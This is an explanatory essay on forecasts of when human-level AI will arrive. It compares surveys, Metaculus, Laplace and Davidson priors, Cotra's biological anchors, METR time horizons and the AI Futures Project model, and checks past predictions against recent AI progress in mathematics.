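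Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is the best answer if the institute scores by squared error, as titotal reports it does. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither answer matches the person's own 23% estimate, and few people are likely to do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted he had misread the question.

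The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper, which now reports that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. It made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger defended the format, arguing that a vote gives the institute something to score in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that it lets a panelist who will call any outcome rapid give a useful forecast of what the others will say, and added that the error affected one question among many and none of the main findings. titotal agreed that the error didn't discredit the rest of the report, but proposed also asking panelists directly how likely the scenarios are, so that readers can separate opinions about AI from opinions about the panel.

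Bouchard's other main objection, which rewording the report doesn't resolve, was that even the "slow" scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by the end of 2030. Any panelists who thought that too fast had no slower option to choose, and the list itself may have raised their expectations.

The AGI question in the eighth wave is clearer because panelists give a probability, but it is still the probability of a vote. If a panelist thinks the panel would recognise real AGI 90% of the time and declare it wrongly 20% of the time, an 80% chance of a majority implies an 86% chance of AGI. The error is in the opposite direction from the scenario example, because an unreliable panel makes high probabilities lower and low ones higher. It is fair to allow a few points either way.

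### Metaculus

Anyone can register on the forecasting site Metaculus and make or update forecasts at any time. The site combines the forecasts and scores people when questions resolve. Its main question on human-level AI is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A copy with the same title on the prediction market Manifold reproduces the first criterion, a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The system must also have robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions, and expertise in many fields. It must be a single system, not a collection of specialised programs.

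The date has moved both ways:

| When | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| Early 2023 | October 2031 |
| About February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| About July 2026 | November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported the 26-year jump between early 2022 and early 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The February 2026 date comes from a page that Longterm Wiki saved. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, found a similar pattern among individual forecasters. Most moved their dates later over 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier.

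In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast gave a 50% chance that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036, and a 25% chance that it would arrive sooner. The median for "weakly general" AI, an easier standard that doesn't require robotics, was September 2027.

Neither forecast gives a figure for 2100, but the February 2025 version allows an estimate. The community then put a 75% chance on general AI arriving by 2038 and a 1.7% chance on it arriving after 2199. A constant hazard rate between those dates gives about 91% by 2100. The rate implied for the years just before 2038 was several times higher than this constant rate and probably falls gradually afterwards, so the figure for 2100 is probably above 91%.

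The Metaculus figure is well above the XPT and LEAP figures. One reason may be that people interested in AI are more likely to forecast about it, and some XPT teams thought that Metaculus leaned towards early dates. Another may be scoring. A Metaculus forecaster gains nothing by allowing for a civilisation-ending disaster, because no one would score the forecast if it happened. The incentive is therefore to forecast as though there will be no such disaster, so the Metaculus figure may be closer than the others to a probability conditional on no catastrophe. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem because forecasters are scored regardless of what happens to the world.

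*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), an older Metaculus question, stood at 96% in November 2025, with about 2,800 forecasters. Under its criteria, which appear on a related Manifold market, *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, three interviewers put the same exam questions to a machine and to graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science over two hours. The forecast for 2040 implies a probability of at least 96% by 2100, but only for a machine that does as well as the students in an exam on these three subjects.

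Metaculus also runs conditional questions, and here too the condition is usually about AI. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if AI reaches parity with humans by 2040, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Other questions cover economic growth, employment or the risk of human extinction five years after AGI.

### Short-run skill and long-run questions

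The case for giving superforecasters special weight depends on their record, which covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The year 2100 is about 90 times as far away as the 300-day events.

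The XPT offers some evidence about accuracy on longer-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule.

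The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. It did not report the same test for the AGI dates, but the result makes it hard to settle the disagreement by deferring to the most accurate participants. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did in the XPT. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with the last 18 months of progress, found the same.

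Skill at short-range forecasting may carry over badly to long-range questions. On short questions the best guess is often that nothing much will happen, and many XPT questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Starting from the status quo works well over 300 days, but small yearly chances add up over 74 years, and the same habit could then produce figures that are too low. This is a reason to treat the XPT superforecasters' 75% as cautious, although it doesn't show how much to add.

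AI forecasters can't yet fill the gap either. The institute's July 2026 analysis suggested that they had caught up with superforecasters on an evolving set of ordinary questions. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts consulted for the article thought they were still behind the top superforecasters on these. The probability of human-level AI given no catastrophe is a conditional question, and it is harder still because it resolves decades from now.

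The next real test of the XPT forecasts comes in 2030, when the first part of the Bostrom question resolves. If Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists, the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 will also resolve, and the superforecasters' 1% forecast for 2030 will look much worse than the AI experts' 9%. If he has not, the result will barely distinguish the two groups, and the forecasts for 2100 could stay open for another 70 years.

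## Estimates from base rates, computing power and measured trends

Surveys and forecasting tournaments record people's conclusions about human-level AI but rarely their reasoning. A numerical model makes the reasoning explicit, so a reader who doubts an assumption can adjust it and see how much the estimate changes. Published models put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 anywhere from 5% to near certainty, and the lowest estimates come from the models that use the least information about present AI.

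### Laplace's rule

The simplest model uses only the fact that people have worked on AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not built human-level AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the method to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied it to AI.

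Assume that every year of research has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows p. Before research starts, treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1 ÷ (n + 1) gives the chance that m more failures follow the n that have already happened, which is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in those m years is the remainder:

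m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Davidson counted 64 years without success up to 2020. The formula then gives a chance of success of 16 ÷ 81, or 20%, by 2036 and 80 ÷ 145, or 55%, by 2100. If we also count 2021 to 2026 as failures, the chance by 2100 falls to 74 ÷ 145, or 51%. Each further year without success will lower it by another 0.7 percentage points.

This seemingly cautious estimate starts absurdly high. Treating every p as equally likely gives researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that the early optimism carries through to today's forecast. Only the record of failure lowers the estimate, so if it began much too high, it is probably still too high.

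The estimate also depends on the start date. Davidson tried 1800, around the Industrial Revolution, and 2000, when computing power to match the brain's had become affordable. Starting in 1800 gives a probability of 7% by 2036 and 27% by 2100, while starting in 2000 gives 43% and 79%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years of research falls from 91% to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. After 64 years of failure, though, the choice between months and years changes the probability for 2100 by less than one percentage point. Other units change the estimate far more. When Davidson counted each year of one researcher's work as an attempt, the probability by 2036 came to 71%.

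### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the idea of repeated attempts but chose a more sensible starting point. Laplace's rule behaves as though researchers had already seen one success and one failure before they began. Davidson calls these "virtual" observations and adds many more virtual failures. With one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, and after n failed years the chance of success within m more is

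m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 brings back Laplace's rule.

To choose N, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects take, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, or inventions that change the nature of work. In the report's made-up example, a first-year chance of 1 in 61 would fit if a quarter of hard problems in computer science were solved within 20 years. Davidson considered all the real comparisons weak but settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central value. These figures are for AGI that can do virtually any cognitive task, leaving out physical work, as well as any human and for no more money.

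The formula gives these probabilities by 2100, counting from the end of 2020:

| Chance of success in the first year | Research starts in 1956 | Research starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 55% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 40% |
| 1 in 300 | 18% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 7% |

The starting year matters a lot under Laplace's rule but very little when the first-year chance is 1 in 300, because someone who already expected the work to take centuries learns little from 44 extra years of failure.

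The unit of trial matters more. Davidson also counted attempts by percentage increases in the total number of researcher-years, and by increases in the computing power that developers use to train the largest systems. Both were growing quickly in 2021, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more attempts than the same number of calendar years suggests. The results for 2036 were:

| Unit of trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
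|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson averaged the versions to get an overall estimate. He initially gave 30% weight to each of the three units and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights because AGI had not yet been built. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a **20% chance by 2100**. Other choices he found plausible gave 5% and 35% by 2100.

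The central estimate is an 8% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2020 and 2036, and a 12% chance that it arrives between 2036 and 2100. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power can't keep multiplying at recent rates, so attempts become rarer after 2036. The implied yearly chance of arrival, if it hasn't already happened, falls from about 0.5% to about 0.2%.

Human-level AI may need several breakthroughs in sequence, which a series of identical attempts can't represent, so Davidson also built models with several steps. These gave much lower chances in the early decades. Their later estimates were within a factor of two of the main model's, because they contained no information on how many steps remained in 2020.

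A more serious weakness is that the method leaves out how good AI has become. Davidson did this on purpose, to work out what someone should believe if all they had learned since 1956 was what resources went into AI each year and whether it had succeeded. In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Since then it has probably had the opposite effect. Between 2020 and the end of 2026, AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected, yet the calendar-year version with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 would have lowered the probability of AGI by 2100 from 18% to 17%.

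### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that does use information about current systems, but only the amount of computation used to train them. The forecast is for transformative AI, which Cold Takes describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, its central assumption is that computing power is a key bottleneck, so growth in computing power can stand in for progress in AI.

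The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. The forecast then has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOPs it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Biology supplies several guesses, the "anchors".
2. Give each guess a weight. Cotra put 90% on the anchors together and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.
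3. Forecast the largest training run that a developer could afford in each future year, from spending and the price of computation, and then allow for better algorithms that get more out of each operation. The result is called effective compute.
4. For each year, add up the weight of all the requirements that effective compute has reached. The totals form a cumulative curve.

Most of the anchors start from the human brain. As a crude example, if a brain did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 30 years of life, about 10⁹ seconds, would take 10²⁴ operations, which is within a factor of ten of GPT-3's training. A machine might learn far less efficiently than a child, though, so Cotra also estimated the computation needed to train a network the size of a brain. This depends on the length of the tasks the network must learn to plan and finish, so she made separate estimates for tasks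 lasting seconds, weeks and years.

The largest anchor is the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOPs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the estimate counts only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that other animals would add almost nothing to the total.

Cotra's median date was about 2050. Her probability by 2100 was therefore at least 50%, and it could hardly exceed 90% unless developers also met requirements above every anchor. It was more likely in the upper half of that range, because her inputs had effective compute growing about 3.6 times a year. At that pace, developers would reach 10³⁵ FLOPs around 2042 and even the evolution anchor around 2060. Growth might well slow before then, but developers would have another forty years to reach that anchor by 2100.

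Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI also speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs against data collected since 2020 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, three times as fast as Cotra and Davidson had assumed. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030.

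Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it turned out to be about 200%. She had forecast spending and chip prices fairly well. Her main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, which implies progress of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can improve more quickly on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. Later work found that progress is faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and by then matching a 2012 image classifier was easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

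Several critics had attacked the model before its dates looked wrong:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach has appeared, and that the anchors matter less than they seem to. The most plausible one is near the middle, and dropping all the others hardly changes the result.
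- The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing power would go on getting cheaper. In passing, the same critique pointed out that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper, which turned out to be the more important objection.
- Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, thought that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs that ought to have had their own ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

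These errors matter much less for the 2100 estimate than for the median date. With faster growth, developers reach each anchor sooner, but at either growth rate they reach all of them this century. The growth rate also has little bearing on the 10% that Cotra set aside. The weakest assumption behind the 2100 estimate is that enough computation will produce transformative AI at all, and correcting the growth rate can't test that.

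### METR's time horizons

Measured trends address it more directly, because they track what AI can do, not what goes into it. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times. Long tasks are usually harder for the AI, so METR fits a logistic curve, under which the odds of success fall smoothly as the human time t increases:

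ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β (ln h − ln t)

P is the chance that the system completes the task, and β sets how steeply that chance falls. At t = h the chance is exactly 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

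Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how the horizon has grown:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same data, finds even faster recent growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalls that her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that in February.

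The newest individual figures are poor. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limit. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially.

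A working year, about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. If the trend continues, AI would reach it in late 2028 at one doubling every 131 days, or in early 2030 at the slower long-run rate. A forty-year career, 80,000 hours, is 12.7 doublings away, and AI would reach it in late 2032 at the slower rate. AI would still fall short of that at the end of 2100 only if the horizon doubled no more than about once every six years, one-eleventh of the long-run rate.

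Measurement errors therefore hardly affect the result for 2100. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would make the doubling time itself wrong.

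Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on METR's chart was of this easier kind, which is a reason to extrapolate from recent models instead of the whole series.

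The weakest assumption is that success on these tasks carries over to other work. METR selects self-contained tasks with clear criteria so that a computer can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human comparison group is small and biased. Real work involves other people, limited resources and mistakes with serious consequences, which METR's tasks mostly lack. METR accepts much of this, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

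METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field a thousand times behind software would be ten doublings late, or about five and a half years at the slower rate. That delay would matter little to a forecast for 2100 if the lagging fields improve at a similar pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a reason to doubt that they will. In data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only five months at one company, but slower growth would affect a long forecast much more than a lower starting level would.

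### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an early 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027, turns such measurements into dates. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces its approach back through Davidson's 2023 model and Cotra's anchors to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. His date moved from 2010 in a 1988 forecast to 2040 in a 1999 one, which shows how sensitive such reasoning can be.

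The model uses effective compute, as Cotra's did, but replaces the biological estimates with METR's measurements. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate the time horizon this would require and the effective compute needed to reach it, then project spending, chips and algorithms forward. In the model, algorithms improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, so later milestones arrive sooner. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds evidence on how much AI speeds up developers' work and on AI companies' revenue.

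The forecast has moved both later and earlier. According to the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the December 2025 model gave May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than the group's earlier forecast. The new version allowed for shortages of electricity and chips and for delays in building data centres. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group judged AI progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in *AI 2027*. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

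The largest change came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

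The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think an AI able to do all of AI research will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of this update but puts the chance of reaching the AI research milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

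The assumption with the least data behind it is how much AI will accelerate its own development. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the pace. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Anthropic's near doubling falls short of a tripling, covers one company and uses a different measure, but it came with more than two years of the forecast period left. The group's early dates become more likely if the acceleration continues, but if it fades, the model's dates could return to the 2030s, still more than sixty years before 2100.

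### Why the figures for 2100 differ so much

None of these models includes a chance of nuclear war or any other disaster that stops research, so their figures are closer than tournament forecasts to probabilities conditional on no catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Model | Computing power and money | AI doing AI research | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
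| Laplace's rule, from 1956 | No role | No role | 51%, counting from the end of 2026 |
| Davidson (2021) | Growth adds attempts, and slows after 2036 | No role | 20%, with a range of 5% to 35% |
| Cotra (2020) | Effective compute grows about 3.6 times a year | No role until Davidson's 2023 version | Between 50% and 90% |
| METR's trend | Growth like that since 2019 | Only the help already present in the trend | Near certain for well-specified software tasks |
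| AI Futures Project | Growth within limits on power and chips | Speeds up progress increasingly | At least 35% to 65%, its figure for white-collar work before 2028 |

The agreement among the models that use computing power is weaker evidence than it appears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that such models now centre on the 2030s and that several independent methods have moved towards earlier dates. But the AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons as an input and borrows the idea of effective compute from Cotra and Davidson. If effective compute is a poor guide to ability outside software, all of these models are wrong in the same direction.

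Davidson's 20% can be consistent with the trend models, because Davidson offered it as a prior, a probability to hold before looking at how capable AI is, and invited readers to update it. The update depends on a judgement of how many times more likely the progress since 2020 is if human-level AI is coming by 2100 than if it isn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If that factor is 16, the odds become 16 to 4, which is 80%. Reaching 90% takes a factor of 36. A factor of 16 would raise Davidson's low estimate of 5% to 46%, and the high estimate of 35% to 90%.

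A factor of 16 is easy to defend for AI that does office work. If machines were never going to manage such work, they would be unlikely to progress from 30-second programming tasks to 12-hour ones within a few years. The factor is harder to defend for HLMI, which includes physical work, because AI could become excellent at programming even if robots remained clumsy until 2100.

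## Past forecasts compared with what AI does now

How much the progress since 2020 should raise an estimate for 2100 depends partly on how accurate past AI forecasts have been. Forecasters have erred in both directions. Their early dates for human-level AI passed without it, which is a reason to trust today's early dates less. But in the past few years AI has gained many particular abilities sooner than they expected, so the survey dates may be too late.

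### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a human's.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If a predictor had named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He replaced a range with its midpoint and a group's answers with their median. Some people had given dates only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, and he left these dates unchanged because the list had about equal numbers of each. He classed 62 predictions as expert, from people in fields such as AI research and software, and 33 as non-expert, mostly from journalists, writers and amateurs.

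About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, and so did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Expert dates were often 50 years apart. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a very similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of feedback on a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

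These results are weaker evidence against present forecasts than they seem. Predictions could have failed by 2012 only if they were fairly short-range. Judging forecasters only by the year by which they saw a 50% chance of success also makes good ones look bad, since even a perfect forecaster should see half of those years pass without success. With 33 non-experts, the comparison could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the groups. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, questioned the broader claim that the field always overpromises. He thought that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how extreme even that period's best-known predictions were.

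It is also hard to tell in advance which forecasters to trust. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They think the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its time, but it was very wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider whose criticism antagonised AI researchers, was much closer to the truth. Volunteers who scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions found them surprisingly good, though Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

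The scatter matters less for 2100. If someone in 2012 expected human-level AI in 20 years and was off by 50, it would still arrive before 2100. Only seven of the 95 dates fell after that year, three of them from experts. This doesn't imply a 93% probability of human-level AI by 2100, because people who thought it impossible had no date to give.

### The milestones of 2009

The AGI-09 participants forecast when AI would reach abilities short of human level, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Their median date for third-grade ability was 2030, and AI reached that level sooner.

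The Turing test forecast is harder to score. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. But the AGI-09 median forecast of 2040 was for an hour's conversation, and that date is still 14 years away.

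The median forecast for Nobel-quality science was 2045. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician and an AI in November 2026 is at least as important as much prize-winning work. If it counts, the milestone came 19 years before the median date. A stricter standard might require a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine, where ideas usually also have to pass experimental tests. The 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry recognised AI's effect on science (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*), but they went to people.

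A straight line from the group's median 10% date of 2020 to the 50% date of 2045 gives about a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2026, so arrival that year would not have astonished them. They had chosen to work on AGI, which made them the group most likely to be too optimistic, but their forecast for science may have been too pessimistic.

### Millennium Prize problems

AI researchers made a much larger error about mathematics. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, about 250 people gave dates for each of 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues found that they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do all but six of the tasks within ten years. One of the six was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which they expected to take about 27 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for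 each.

A year later, in the December 2024 wave, researchers placed this milestone even further off, at about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2026. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It failed but improved a known result on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that week that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved another of the seven, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. It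 was only the second Millennium problem to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

On 6 October another OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, in Hindustan Times, quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had not expected to live to see even the October result.

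The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, members of the Lean community had certified it and separate checking programs had validated it. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody can forecast. They distinguished "grind", which yields to more work and money, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. They thought the problem's age hinted that it wouldn't be solved soon.

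AI took three years to solve a Millennium problem instead of the forecast 27, and the forecast may have been off by even more. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year if it chose to. OpenAI had solved one by September 2026, so the task probably became feasible in 2025.

Other forecasters had more recent information and still expected a long wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 experts gave a median probability of 60% that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. This is an easier standard than solving a problem independently, because a human may do much of the work. On Metaculus (2024), 17 people forecast when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published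 in a peer-reviewed journal.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 50% by about 2050 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| Expert panel (LEAP) | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd, a member of the panel | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | 50% by December 2035 |

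Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single event can't refute a 10% forecast. But the 2027 forecast from the panel's median expert would have a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster said that the question hadn't felt harder than the others, but that only the accuracy of the answers would show how hard it was.

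The panel also underestimated AI on FrontierMath, a set of math problems with known answers that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to Todd. Only 23% of the experts had expected 90% or more by 2030.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

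### Abilities that came late

Other forecasters expected progress too soon. In 1950 Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would fool people about 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Jones and Bergen's results suggest that machines did gain this ability, but about 25 years later than he expected. Another forecaster on Armstrong and Sotala's list predicted in 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professionals within a decade.

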